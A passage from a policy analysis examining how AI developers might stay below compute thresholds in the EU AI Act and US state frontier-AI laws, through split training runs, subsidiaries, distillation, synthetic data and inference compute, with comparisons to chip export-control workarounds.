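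Some in the industry had asked for this. An unsigned submission in the German parliament's lobbying register, *Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, urged the Commission to remove the rule on combined compute. It argued that modifiers might not know the original figure, since developers would have to disclose it only to the authorities. It also gave the example of a small company whose tiny modification pushes a model from just below 10^25 to above the threshold. That company would take on all the duties for a model with systemic risk, so it might avoid making even a small safety improvement.

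The first objection is weakened by the draft's existing exemption for modifiers who couldn't reasonably be expected to know the original model's compute. Where a developer has published the number of parameters and the amount of training data, anyone can use the formula to estimate the compute. The second objection is more serious, because a company that adds 10^22 FLOP to a model trained with 9.995 × 10^24 FLOP shouldn't have to run a large risk assessment programme.

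A revised rule could meet that objection by setting a minimum for the compute used in modifications. It might read: "A downstream modifier is also the provider of the modified model if the original model was not classified as having systemic risk, the modifications together used more than 1 percent of its training compute, and the cumulative compute, including the original training, exceeds the threshold in Article 51(2)." The word "together" is meant to stop a series of firms from each adding slightly less than 1 percent. Similarly, the EU's procurement directive lets buyers exempt small lots but caps their combined value at 20 percent of the purchase. The 1 percent figure is only an illustration. The modification in the example used 32 percent of the original model's training compute, so a much higher minimum would also cover it.

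The Commission could adopt such a rule quickly by amending its own guidelines. The rule would be harder to challenge if it were in the Act itself, because the second firm could then no longer argue that the law left it out.

This may matter little for now. In July 2025 the Commission thought few modifications would exceed a third of the original compute. It expected that number to rise as companies spent more on modifying models, and described the test as mainly forward-looking.

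### The same chain under American law

The American threshold is ten times higher, so suppose four independent firms each add 6 × 10^25 operations to the same model. After the second firm finishes, the total is 1.2 × 10^26.

In California and New York, the count for a frontier model includes the original training run and later changes that "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model". That wording seems to cover a model that began with a different company, so the second firm's version is probably a frontier model. But that version may have no frontier developer. A frontier developer must have used, or intend to use, enough computing power to meet the threshold, and the second firm has used only 6 × 10^25. A regulator could reply that the technical specifications include the original run, so anyone who builds on it should count it too, and the text supports that reading as well.

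Illinois's wording is better suited to covering divided work. The engrossed version of the bill defines a frontier developer as a person who trains a frontier model "using computing power that meets the technical specifications". It doesn't expressly require that person to have used all the computing power, which makes it easier to argue that the second firm, and every firm after it, is training a frontier model and has to report.

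New York could clear up some of this without a new law. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), the amended RAISE Act gives the state's Department of Financial Services broad rulemaking authority. California's legislature would have to act, but the Department of Technology's yearly review of the law gives it an occasion to do so. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) notes that the review covers the definition of "frontier developer" as well as "frontier model."

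### Subsidiaries, spin-offs and joint ventures

The three state laws have almost identical rules about related companies, as the table shows.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Trained or initiated the training of a frontier model, and has used or intends to use enough computing power | As in California | Trains or initiates the training of a frontier model with enough computing power |
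| Person | Not in the list of definitions | Includes joint ventures and groups "acting in concert" | As in New York |
| Affiliate | A person "controlling, controlled by, or under common control with" another, directly or indirectly | As in California | As in California |
| Large frontier developer | Had revenue above $500 million in the preceding calendar year, together with its affiliates | As in California | As in California |

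The clause on affiliates applies to revenue, not computing. If a company with revenue of $2 billion sets up a subsidiary to train its models, the subsidiary counts as large even if it earns nothing. A parent that hides its ownership behind a shell company is still an affiliate, but the regulator has to discover the connection.

If the parent divided one training run among four subsidiaries, no clause would expressly require adding up their operations. This hardly matters in New York and Illinois, because a parent and subsidiaries working on one model are clearly a group acting in concert. In California, the regulator would have to show that the parent initiated the training and used the combined computing power. That shouldn't be hard, but the legislature could remove any doubt by adding "together with its affiliates" to the condition on computing power, as it did for revenue.

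The rules are also unclear in Europe. The Commission's examples of providers don't mention subsidiaries, so the Commission would have to establish that a subsidiary was acting on its parent's behalf. A subsidiary that continues training its parent's model on the parent's instructions is clearly doing so. A subsidiary with its own managers, budget and customers might claim to be an independent modifier and use the one-third test. The procurement directive makes a similar exception for schools that do their own buying, and investigators have to check who really made the decisions.

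The state laws use control, not day-to-day independence, to decide whether a subsidiary's revenue counts. That test is easy to apply, but it gives companies a reason to consider giving up control. Suppose the company with $2 billion in revenue spins off its AI laboratory as a separate company with $300 million in revenue. Both companies have many shareholders, and nobody controls either of them. The laboratory then trains the model with 2.4 × 10^26 operations. It is still a frontier developer, so it has to publish a transparency report and report serious incidents. But it is no longer a large frontier developer, because its former parent's revenue doesn't count, so it doesn't have to publish a safety framework in any of the three states or hire an auditor each year in Illinois.

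The difference is even greater in New York, where the act's main penalty clause lets the attorney general seek civil penalties only from large frontier developers. A smaller developer that fails to report an incident breaks the law but faces no fine under that clause.

A new company could also benefit from the timing, because the laws use revenue from the preceding calendar year and a laboratory founded in March 2027 would have had none in 2026. It's unclear whether the regulator should count the affiliates a developer has now or those it had during that year. If past affiliates count, the former parent's revenue might still be included for a while after the spin-off.

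A company that avoids an audit through a spin-off gives up control of what may be its most valuable business. It would give up less in a joint venture. Two large companies could each own half of a new company and secure access to its models by contract. Whether the owners' revenue counts depends on the meaning of "control", which none of the three laws explains in its list of definitions. If control means being able to decide alone, neither owner has it, and the joint venture is large only if its own revenue exceeds $500 million. If control includes the power to decide jointly, both owners are affiliates. Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act* takes the broad view that affiliates could include major investors.

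These arrangements don't change the number of operations. The joint venture counts as one person training one model, so if the training uses more than 10^26 operations, the venture is a frontier developer regardless of who owns it. It would also be the provider in Europe, where the duties for models with systemic risk don't depend on revenue.

New York's first version of the law was harder to avoid in this way. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains that this version counted a developer as large if its total spending on computing exceeded $100 million and at least one frontier model had cost it over $5 million. A well-funded laboratory with little revenue would have met that test once it had spent that much. The amended version replaced the spending test with California's revenue test.

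The amended act makes ownership more visible by requiring a large frontier developer in New York to file a statement. If the developer or its ultimate parent is privately held, the statement must name everyone who owns at least 5 percent of it or did in the previous five years. The developer must renew the statement every two years, and sooner if ownership of the model changes hands. The filings would help the state notice a large developer preparing to pass its model to another company. However, the state would most need to know who owns the joint ventures and spin-offs that don't count as large, and these never have to file.

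### Partners without a formal agreement

*Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) proposes a definition of "developer" that would cover many of these arrangements. Under this definition, a developer is the entity that undertakes the process of creating a model, and it can consist of several legal entities in formal partnership. It would have to count the computing it pays for through purchases and partnerships as well as its own. Four partners with 6 × 10^25 FLOP each would be a single developer with 2.4 × 10^26 FLOP, whether or not any of them controlled the others. The definition would also cover the joint venture's owners, at least for computing.

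They exempt resources that anyone can get for free, such as a model whose parameters are public, so a developer that builds on such a model wouldn't have to count the computing behind it. Their reasons are that the records for open models are often unreliable and that everyone already has access to those models' capabilities. The second reason is less convincing when a developer adds a lot of further training, because the result can be more capable than anything previously available for free.

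Developers could abuse this exception by publishing a half-trained model and then continuing to train it as though it were somebody else's. Casper and colleagues therefore suggest that developers should still count their own recent releases, such as those from the six months before they began developing the new model. Partners count as one developer, so one partner also couldn't avoid the count by publishing its part for another to continue. But Casper and colleagues acknowledge that this works only if the partners have a formal agreement, and they leave crowdsourced and other loosely organised projects to more detailed standards.

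In the chain example, if the first firm's model is open and the firms have no agreement, the second firm would count only its own 2.9 × 10^24 FLOP. The European annex would require it to count more, because the annex includes the computing used to produce existing parameters, whether or not they are public. The exception would keep small companies that modify open models out of the rules, but it would also make it easier for a chain of firms to avoid the count.

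The phrase "acting in concert" in New York and Illinois goes further, because it doesn't mention a formal agreement. Two companies that arrange to train a model in turn could count as one person even if they never sign anything. A regulator would need evidence of the arrangement, such as messages between the companies, payments, shared staff or a second training run booked before the first firm released its model. Casper and colleagues also want developers to file itemised reports that explain how each activity relied on open resources. If both firms had to file one, the regulator could at least see that the second firm had continued where the first stopped, and ask why.

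## Does computation spent on other models, on data or after training count?

A developer can also keep its final training run small by doing much of the computation outside it. It can train a large model and use it to teach a smaller one, generate training data with other models, or build on a model it already has. It can also train a model less and let it compute for longer when it answers questions. The AI laws count some of this computation, but they mostly leave out training the larger teacher model and all computation after release.

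Public buyers can similarly separate preparatory work from the main purchase. Suppose a ministry needs a computer system worth 110,000, and purchases above 100,000 require open competition. It pays one firm 80,000 to design the system and another 30,000 to build it. If the ministry planned both purchases from the start, an investigator could argue that they serve one economic and technical function and belong together. If it bought the design years ago for another project and now reuses it, that argument is much weaker. A developer that spends 8 × 10^25 FLOP on a teacher model and 3 × 10^25 on its student divides its work in the same proportions.

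The table shows which work counts under the annex to the European Commission's 2025 guidelines and under the counting rule that the three state laws share. Under the annex, providers should count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities, apart from a list of exceptions. The state laws name a few things that the total must include and don't mention the rest.

| Where the computation goes | EU (10^25) | State laws (10^26) |
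|---|---|---|
| The developer's own fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | Counts | Counts |
| Training an earlier model whose parameters the developer reuses | Counts | Counts if the new model is a modification of the old one |
| Training a teacher model | Doesn't count | Not mentioned |
| Generating synthetic data that stays private | Counts | Not mentioned |
| Generating synthetic data that is public | Doesn't count | Not mentioned |
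| Training a reward model, which scores another model's answers during reinforcement learning | Doesn't count | Not mentioned |
| Answering users' questions after release | Doesn't count | Doesn't count |

### Fine-tuning

Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, looked for ways to make a model more capable without crossing a compute threshold. Executive Order 14110, still in force when they wrote, didn't specify whether fine-tuning counted, so a developer could have stopped just below 10^26 operations and called the rest of the training fine-tuning. The state laws have since closed this gap for a developer working on its own model.

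Pistillo and Villalobos wanted a narrower rule, under which fine-tuning would count only if it used more than 15 percent of the original training compute. They derived this number from a scaling law in which a model's error falls in proportion to compute raised to the power of 0.15. They treat a 2 percent fall in error as the smallest that clearly exceeds random variation. To achieve it, a developer has to multiply the training compute by

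0.98^(−1/0.15) ≈ 1.144

This is an increase of 14.4 percent, which they rounded up. The rule would spare the many people who slightly adjust other people's models. Hugging Face, a website for sharing models, listed more than 80,000 modified versions of Meta's Llama models at the time.

But the scaling law describes more pre-training, and fine-tuning can achieve much more per operation. Pistillo and Villalobos mention one technique that greatly improved performance on some tasks with 0.1 to 1 percent of the pre-training compute. *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*, which the research group Epoch AI wrote in 2025 with Google DeepMind staff, compares OpenAI's GPT-4o with o1, a model that OpenAI probably built by training GPT-4o to reason. The extra training likely took less than 10 percent of GPT-4o's pre-training compute, yet the score on a test of difficult science questions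 rose from 48 to 77 percent. Part of that gain came from letting o1 think for longer before answering, and OpenAI hasn't published the compute figures. Still, a 15 percent rule would probably not have covered the training that contributed to this improvement.

The state laws avoid this problem by counting all computation spent on fine-tuning. If a developer trains a model with 9 × 10^25 operations and fine-tunes it with another 1.2 × 10^25, the fine-tuning is only 13 percent of the original run, but the total of 1.02 × 10^26 is above the threshold. A developer that already has to measure the original run can easily count its own fine-tuning too.

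### Reusing an earlier model

In model expansion, a developer adds new, untrained parameters to a finished model and continues training. The larger model learns faster than one trained from scratch. Pistillo and Villalobos collected experiments in which model expansion saved 20 to 76 percent of the compute, depending on the method.

A developer can't restart the count simply by expanding an earlier model, because the annex includes the compute used to produce any parameters the expansion starts from, and under the state laws expansion is presumably a "material modification" of the earlier model.

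The developer does keep the saving from expansion. If expansion halves the compute a model needs, a run of 6 × 10^25 can produce a model that would otherwise have needed 1.2 × 10^26. Pistillo and Villalobos would correct for this by lowering the American threshold to 5 × 10^25 for expanded models, or even to 2 × 10^25. But the saving comes from a more efficient method, not from hiding or separating work. A regulator that lowered the threshold for every efficient method would need good measurements of each one, and the range for expansion, 20 to 76 percent, is too wide.

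Developers can also combine several existing models into one. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study by outside experts for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, discuss a large model built from ten smaller ones of 10^25 FLOP each. The total is 10^26 FLOP, but ten similar models combined don't have ten times the ability of one, so the researchers suggest counting only the largest. They admit that a developer could hide compute this way, by combining one large model with many slightly smaller ones, but they saw no evidence that anyone was doing it. The annex adds up the training compute of all the models in the combination, which may overstate what the result can do but prevents developers from hiding compute this way.

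### Teacher models

In distillation, a student model learns from the output of a teacher model, which is usually larger. The teacher may generate text for the student to imitate. It may also provide the probabilities it assigns to each possible next word, which contain more information than the word alone.

Distillation can greatly reduce the compute needed to train a student model. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, an early student model that kept 97 percent of its teacher's capabilities with 3 percent of the teacher's training compute. Companies have a good commercial reason to distill models, since a small model is faster and cheaper to run. Meta distilled the smaller Llama 4 models from a much larger model, Behemoth.

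Pistillo and Villalobos give a rough, early estimate that distillation and related kinds of reuse can cut the compute needed for a model of similar ability by up to about ten times. They note that the experiments behind their estimates weren't designed to measure compute savings. Some of the results show only that the student was smaller than the teacher, and a smaller model can still take a lot of compute to train. In one set of experiments that did compare compute, the best students needed 60 percent less than models trained without a teacher, a 2.5-fold saving. One student of a Llama model saved far more, taking a fiftieth of the compute.

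All these savings exclude the compute used for the teacher. A developer that trains a teacher only to produce one student may use more compute in total than if it had trained the student directly. Distillation makes more economic sense if the developer wants the teacher anyway or can use it for several students. These ordinary reasons for distillation also make it hard to prove that a developer chose it to avoid a threshold.

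The EU annex exempts the training of the teacher model. New York originally had a rule against splitting compute between teacher and student. The first version of its RAISE Act also covered models distilled from a frontier model if the distillation cost more than $5 million in compute, according to the law firm Skadden's alert *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law* (2026). Cooley reports that the 2026 amendment removed that clause when it brought the definition into line with California's.

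A regulator in New York might still argue that a student model "was trained using" its teacher's computing power as well as its own. The developer would answer that the legislature deleted a clause on exactly this point, which seems the stronger argument.

Even the original clause wouldn't have covered the student in the example. It applied only if the teacher was a frontier model, and a teacher of 8 × 10^25 operations is below the threshold. Pistillo and Villalobos suggest a similar rule, which would cover any student whose teacher was above the threshold, but it has the same gap. Alternatively, they suggest lowering the threshold tenfold for distilled models. That would cover the student, since its 3 × 10^25 operations are above the lowered threshold of 10^25, but it relies on the rough tenfold estimate.

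Training a teacher above the threshold already creates some duties for the developer. Suppose the developer trains a teacher with 2 × 10^26 operations, never releases it, and sells only the student. Under the New York State Senate's text of the RAISE Act, it is still a frontier developer because it has trained a frontier model. If it is also a large frontier developer, its published safety framework has to cover the risks of using the teacher internally, and it has to send the state summaries of its assessments of those risks, by default every three months. However, the act doesn't require a transparency report for the student, which is the model that the public will use. Pistillo and Villalobos add that the duties related to the teacher depend on whether regulators check for models that a company doesn't release.

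The California Legislature acknowledges in the findings of *California SB 53* (2025) that models "behind the frontier," which the law's threshold can leave out, may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and that new legislation may then be necessary. Distillation could bring such models sooner.

### Synthetic data

Generating synthetic data, which is training material produced by a model, can take a lot of computation. Epoch AI estimates that the synthetic data for Microsoft's phi-4 took compute equal to about 25 percent of the model's pre-training budget, though it calls phi-4 a relatively extreme case.

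The share can be far higher when a model learns by practising. Erben and colleagues describe AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself. Choosing each move took about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP because the program searched through many possible continuations, while training on that move took about 10^11. A count that left out the games would have missed more than 99 percent of the computation. The state laws would probably count the games if a general-purpose model were trained this way, because they mention reinforcement learning, the method AlphaGo Zero used. They have no comparable wording for text that one language model writes to train another.

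The EU annex is clearer. If the data isn't public, the provider has to count the computation that generated it, including the computation for any samples it threw away. For example, if it generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, it counts the computation for all 100. It doesn't have to count failed data-generation experiments if it discards the results and people only learn from what went wrong.

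The computation used to generate public synthetic data is exempt because a provider may be unable to tell such data apart from other text on the internet. But the exemption doesn't depend on who made the data. A developer could publish its own synthetic data, train on it the next day and leave the computation used to generate it out of the total. Its competitors would then get the data for free, which should discourage most companies from trying this.

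Erben and colleagues would exclude most synthetic data, even if it is private. Under their proposal, computation counts if it directly changes the final model's parameters or creates training material that depends on the model's current state. AlphaGo Zero's games meet the second condition because they reflected how well it played at the time. A synthetic set of maths problems doesn't, because a developer can store it and use it to train many other models, much like a set written by people.

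The distinction is neat, but reusable data can still make a big difference to what a model can do. Erben and colleagues cite an experiment in which further training on synthetic maths problems, using about 2 percent of the original compute, raised a small model's score on school maths questions from 45 to 68 percent. They add that small models still seem to reason less flexibly across subjects than large ones. They also acknowledge that the AI Act's preamble lists synthetic data generation among the activities that count, so the Commission could hardly have left it out altogether.

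### The dispute over what to count

Suppose the teacher in the example has 1 trillion parameters, and the student has 500 billion and trains on 10 trillion tokens. By the formula C = 6ND, the student's training takes 3 × 10^25 FLOP. The teacher processes the same tokens and outputs its probabilities for each one, which takes two operations per parameter per token, or 2 × 10^25 FLOP.

| What the developer counts | Total FLOP | Above 10^26? |
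|---|---|---|
| The student's training | 3 × 10^25 | No |
| The same, plus the teacher's work for the student | 5 × 10^25 | No |
| The same, plus the teacher's own training | 1.3 × 10^26 | Yes |

Even without the teacher's work for the student, the two training runs add up to 1.1 × 10^26.

The first row fits the narrow approach in *Measuring Training Compute*, a 2024 brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body set up by the leading AI companies. The brief recommends leaving out compute spent on versions of a model that the developer discards, because the final model doesn't explicitly include information from them. If a product uses several models that were never trained together, the brief counts each model's compute separately. It doesn't mention distillation, but Casper and colleagues interpret its approach as excluding the teacher model's compute.

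The second row shows the count Erben and colleagues would use for a teacher that doesn't change while the student learns. The EU annex probably gives the same result, since it exempts only the teacher's training and its general rule covers the rest. All three counts put the student well above the EU threshold. But if every total were ten times smaller, the annex's count would be 5 × 10^24, half the threshold, while the full count would be 1.3 × 10^25, above it. The Commission could still classify the student as a systemic-risk model because of its capabilities, whereas the state definitions depend only on the number of operations.

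Casper and colleagues favour the third row. They say a developer should count everything upstream that went into the final model, including the training of its teachers. Otherwise a developer can decide for itself how much of its work counts. It could train a teacher and then a student, each with just under 10^26 operations, and then use the student to teach the next model, so that no model in the series would cross the threshold.

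The main practical objection is that developers often don't know how much compute went into the models they learn from. Erben and colleagues mention UltraFeedback, a collection of synthetic data from 17 different models, many of them from companies that don't disclose their compute. Nobody could work out the total for a student model trained on it. The objection is much weaker when the developer trained the teacher model itself, because it then has the records. This is also when a developer could most easily divide the work on purpose.

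The full count also counts the same work more than once. Suppose the developer uses its teacher for five students of 3 × 10^25 operations each. All the training takes 2.3 × 10^26 operations. But if each student's total includes the teacher's training, the five totals add up to 5.5 × 10^26, and all five students count as frontier models. This may be reasonable, since the aim is to find capable models and each student did learn from the teacher, but it creates more paperwork. The Frontier Model Forum proposes that a developer with several versions of one model should report only the best of them every six months or so, and a regulator could treat the five students similarly.

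Very small students are a harder problem. If a company trains a student with 10^23 operations on the output of a teacher that took 2 × 10^26, the full count makes the student a frontier model, although it is probably far less capable than its teacher. The narrow count is more sensible here. A minimum for the student's own training, like the $5 million in New York's original clause, would exclude such models.

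Casper and colleagues' exemption for free resources also limits what the full count includes. If the teacher in the example is an open model from another company, its training doesn't count, and the total falls back to 5 × 10^25. If the developer itself published the teacher four months before starting work on the student, the teacher's training still counts under the six-month rule, and the total stays at 1.3 × 10^26. The EU's exemption for public synthetic data would be harder to exploit if it had a similar waiting period.

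Every broader count relies on developers to disclose their upstream work. Erben and colleagues suggest that regulators look for models that perform unusually well for their reported compute. A model distilled from an undeclared teacher model should stand out, but so would one trained with better algorithms. To tell the two apart, the regulator would have to ask the developer how it trained the model.

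### Computation after release

A model also uses computation each time it answers a question, and using more often improves the answer. The model might reason step by step, or write many answers and pick the best. A developer can therefore train a smaller model and have it use more computation on each question.

Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times the usual computation per answer can replace about 99 percent of the training compute. Beyond that, performance usually stops improving. In maths and coding, the gains continue for longer, and 100,000 to a million times the usual computation per answer can make up for a 1,000-fold to 10,000-fold cut in training compute. These figures come from the same early evidence as the others, and the trade-off may vary by task.

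The extra compute needed for each answer limits how useful this method is for avoiding a threshold. Suppose a developer trains a model of 150 billion parameters with 3 × 10^24 FLOP instead of a larger one with 3 × 10^26. An ordinary answer of 1,000 tokens from the smaller model takes about 3 × 10^14 FLOP. If each answer needs 1,000 times as much, about a billion answers use up the compute saved in training. A popular chatbot would reach that number quickly. Somebody who needs only a few very good answers, for example to plan a cyberattack, would use only a tiny fraction of the saved compute.

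None of the four laws counts the computation a model uses to answer questions. The state laws count what a developer uses for training, and the AI Act's preamble refers to work done before deployment. Erben and colleagues defend leaving this computation out because the companies that use a model decide how much to spend on each question, while the threshold is for developers. Their argument is less convincing when the developer runs the model itself and sets those limits. Pistillo and Villalobos would convert unusually heavy computation per answer into an equivalent amount of training and add it to the total. They concede that this could be hard to enforce in maths and coding, where so much less training is needed that a regulator would have to watch hundreds of smaller models.

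A developer could also divide the work among several finished models. For example, it could train four specialised models of 6 × 10^25 operations each, instead of one of 2.4 × 10^26, and send each question to the most suitable model. The Frontier Model Forum would count the four separately because they never trained together. Erben and colleagues would too, and they argue that a group of models can usually do only what at least one of its members can do alone. If so, the developer gets four weaker models and the threshold works as intended. But Epoch AI points out that the software around a model can greatly extend what it does, for example by letting it run code or search the web. Four models that check and build on one another's work might therefore achieve more than Erben and colleagues expect.

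## Have firms changed their conduct to stay below compute and chip thresholds?

Some of these arrangements would keep a model below a threshold, but there is little public evidence that any AI developer has divided or rearranged its training to avoid a reporting rule. The evidence on export controls for AI chips is much better. Since 2022, when the United States limited the chips that companies may sell to China, a manufacturer has designed chips to fit the limits, smugglers have bought chips through intermediaries, and Chinese companies have rented chips abroad.

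### What researchers have documented

In *Red Teaming AI Policy*, Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian (2025) looked for ways around the EU AI Act. They studied "avoision", conduct on the line between avoidance and evasion, and listed only tactics that complied with the letter of the law, went against its purpose and benefited the company financially.

Under the heading "FLOP-gaming", they suggest that a company could stay below 10^25 FLOP by training a small model that performs as well as a larger one, or by distilling a model from a teacher above the threshold. They also mention decentralised training, which spreads the work across many devices. They argue that this makes compute hard to measure, so a developer might have a reasonable excuse for not knowing its model had crossed the threshold.

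That excuse seems weak for a company that trains a language model in a few data centres. The formula C = 6ND uses only the number of parameters and the amount of data, and the developer knows both no matter how many sites it uses. The excuse is more plausible in federated learning, where many participants train on data that never leaves their own devices and the coordinator may not know how much data they used. Yew and colleagues want technical standards to specify how to count operations in such cases.

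One paper found "little documentation of avoision in the wild" under the AI Act, because the Act was new and companies were still working out how to respond. It doesn't name any developer that has divided a training run to stay below the compute threshold, so most of its evidence comes from other fields. When the EU began to regulate genetically modified crops, for example, seed producers used radiation and chemicals to create crops with similar qualities that the rules didn't cover.

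Heim and Egan (2023), in *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)*, likewise treated structuring as a risk to watch for. They suggested that the US government collect figures from cloud companies every six months on how much computing they sell to each region. A sudden rise in smaller jobs from one country could be a sign of structuring, or it could mean that companies there were sending small jobs abroad to free up their own chips for training.

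The lack of documented cases is only weak evidence that nobody has split a run. Yew and colleagues published their study in June 2025, before the EU's or California's duties for large models began, and regulators have had little time since to uncover a case. A developer that hides a split also leaves no public record of it, whereas a buyer who splits a purchase usually leaves several contracts in a database.

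### Whether a bunching test would work

An economist could look for bunching among AI models just below 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP. The main problem is the small number of large models. The Czech study used more than 45,000 procurements, while Epoch AI had identified just over 30 models above 10^25 FLOP by June 2025.

A few developers could adjust their models to stay below the American threshold without producing a statistically detectable cluster. Suppose 30 models used between 3.2 × 10^25 and 3.2 × 10^26 FLOP, a tenfold range around the threshold, and an economist sorts them into ten bands, each starting about 26 percent higher than the one before. If the models are evenly spread and nobody manipulates their compute, each band should hold about three. Chance alone would put six or more in a given band about 8 percent of the time, and seven or more about 3 percent of the time. By the usual 5 percent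 standard, the band just below the threshold would need at least seven models before the economist could rule out chance, which is an excess mass of (7 − 3) ÷ 3, or 1.33.

This calculation assumes that the economist knows each model's exact compute. But AI companies usually keep it secret for competitive reasons, according to *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a report from the Chinese technology news site IT之家. Outsiders have to estimate it from clues such as the price of using a model and the number of chips the company has.

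These estimates can be far off. Vladimir Nesov, who estimates the size of AI models, had guessed that some of the Opus models from the AI company Anthropic took about 3 × 10^26 operations. Anthropic then disclosed in December 2026 that most of its recent models had used less than 10^26. In a reply to backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, Nesov lowered the guess from 650 billion to 450 billion active parameters, meaning those the model uses on each token. Nesov also halved the assumed number of training tokens per active parameter, from 120 to 60. With C = 6ND, the two guesses come to:

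old guess: 6 × (6.5 × 10^11) × (7.8 × 10^13) ≈ 3.0 × 10^26

new guess: 6 × (4.5 × 10^11) × (2.7 × 10^13) ≈ 7.3 × 10^25

The estimate fell from three times the American threshold to about three quarters of it, although the models themselves hadn't changed.

Even smaller errors, of up to a factor of two in either direction, would hide a spike. Models that really used 9 × 10^25 FLOP could appear anywhere between 4.5 × 10^25 and 1.8 × 10^26. That range covers about six of the ten bands, so four extra models would add less than one model per band on average. Estimates that cover only pre-training can also make a model appear to be below the threshold when the total compute that counts under the law is above it.

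Comparison with earlier years made the Czech results more convincing, but it would help less here because the size of training runs changes quickly. As in procurement, the test would also miss most splitting, because the parts of a divided run could be far below the threshold.

The Commission could run a better test than an outside economist because the AI Act requires most providers of general-purpose models to document their training compute and give it the documents on request, even for models below 10^25 FLOP. Using these documents would reduce the measurement error, but there would still be few models to study.

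### Strong models that need less compute

Even a clear concentration of models below 10^26 operations could have an innocent explanation. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 4, 2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, reported that most of the Claude models the company released that year used fewer than 10^26 operations, including some of the most capable in the world. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that Kaplan attributed this to rapid progress in algorithms.

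According to backslashN, the figure includes training after pre-training, so Anthropic didn't get below 10^26 by leaving out reinforcement learning. "Most" allows for exceptions, and Nesov thinks Anthropic's largest models probably used more than 10^26.

Kaplan's data also show how much a model can improve without better pre-training, which is measured by "loss", the model's error when it predicts text. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3, which OpenAI had trained to reason, but GPT-4.5 scored 137 and o3 scored 149.

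It seems unlikely that Anthropic has kept its models small to avoid regulation, since a company with that aim would probably not ask for a threshold that covers more of its own models. Sam McCandlish, one of its founders, said that the company has recommended a lower threshold of 10^25 for large developers since June 2026. He expects the change to affect Anthropic more than most other developers, because Anthropic believes it trains its models more efficiently.

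If Nesov is right about the largest Claude models, Anthropic is already subject to the main duties in California, so keeping its smaller models below 10^26 would exempt it from little more than some transparency reports.

The law doesn't cover a model that falls below the compute threshold, whatever the reason. According to IT之家, McCandlish said that reliance on the 10^26 threshold had already left an incident involving Hugging Face outside the rules. A regulator can thus miss a dangerous model even if its developer reports everything honestly and trains it in a single run.

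A change in the threshold would help distinguish avoidance from efficiency. If California lowered its threshold from 10^26 to 10^25 operations and developers began training new models with just under 10^25, avoidance would be the better explanation. Developers who stay below 10^26 only because their methods are efficient would have no reason to adjust their compute to the new threshold.

Kaplan does expect some limits to change how companies train. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had proposed that AI companies agree on limits based partly on pre-training loss and not cross them until they can monitor their models well enough. Kaplan warned that limiting only pre-training could encourage developers to do more reinforcement learning, which may carry its own safety risks. Such a limit would delay a company's next model, giving the company a much stronger reason to avoid it than to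 avoid a duty to publish a report.

### Chips designed to fit the limits

In October 2022, the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China. The restriction applied only to chips that reached both a performance threshold and a threshold for how fast they could exchange data with other chips.

Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, responded with versions for China that exchanged data more slowly. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, Nvidia designed these chips to stay below the limit on connection speed. Nvidia did this legally and openly. It resembles contract shifting more than purchase splitting, since Nvidia changed each product just enough to fit below a limit.

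In October 2023, the Bureau of Industry and Security dropped the 2022 rule's test of connection speed and restricted any chip that exceeded either the old performance limit or a new limit on "performance density", according to a release from the agency. Export Compliance Daily reported that officials said the new measure would cover the A800 and H800, which Nvidia had developed to comply with the 2022 rule.

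The new measure was also a defence against splitting. BIS was worried about customers "simply purchasing a larger number of smaller datacenter AI chips", in words that National Law Review (2023) quotes, because together these could be as powerful as the restricted ones. Performance density is

total processing performance ÷ chip area

Suppose a chip has a performance of 6,000 units and an area of 800 square millimetres, so its density is 7.5. If the designer replaces it with two chips of half the size, each has a performance of 3,000 units and an area of 400 square millimetres. This can put each chip below a performance limit, but its density is still 7.5. The density limit applied only to chips above a minimum performance, so it didn't cover every small chip.

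The broader rule covered many more products, including, as CSET notes, powerful gaming chips and some less powerful data centre chips as well as the chips needed to train the most advanced models. BIS also required exporters to notify it about certain chips just below the limits, so manufacturers could no longer aim for that range without the government's knowledge.

Nvidia then designed another chip for China, the H20, to fit the 2023 limits. In April 2025, the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to export the H20 too.

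The same regulations have a separate threshold for supercomputers, which depends partly on how much space the equipment occupies. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) defines a supercomputer as a system that can perform at least 10^17 operations per second in 64-bit arithmetic, or twice that in 32-bit arithmetic, within 41,600 cubic feet (about 1,200 cubic metres). The bureau confirmed that computers connected over the internet across long distances don't meet the definition. A buyer could therefore spread the same total capacity across several distant sites without having a supercomputer, much as the owner of four smaller data centres had no reportable cluster under Executive Order 14110.

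BIS also expected buyers to act before a new rule took effect. When some companies complained about the short notice they received in 2022, BIS replied that a six-month delay would have given buyers in China time to stockpile parts for future supercomputers.

### Allowances and hidden buyers

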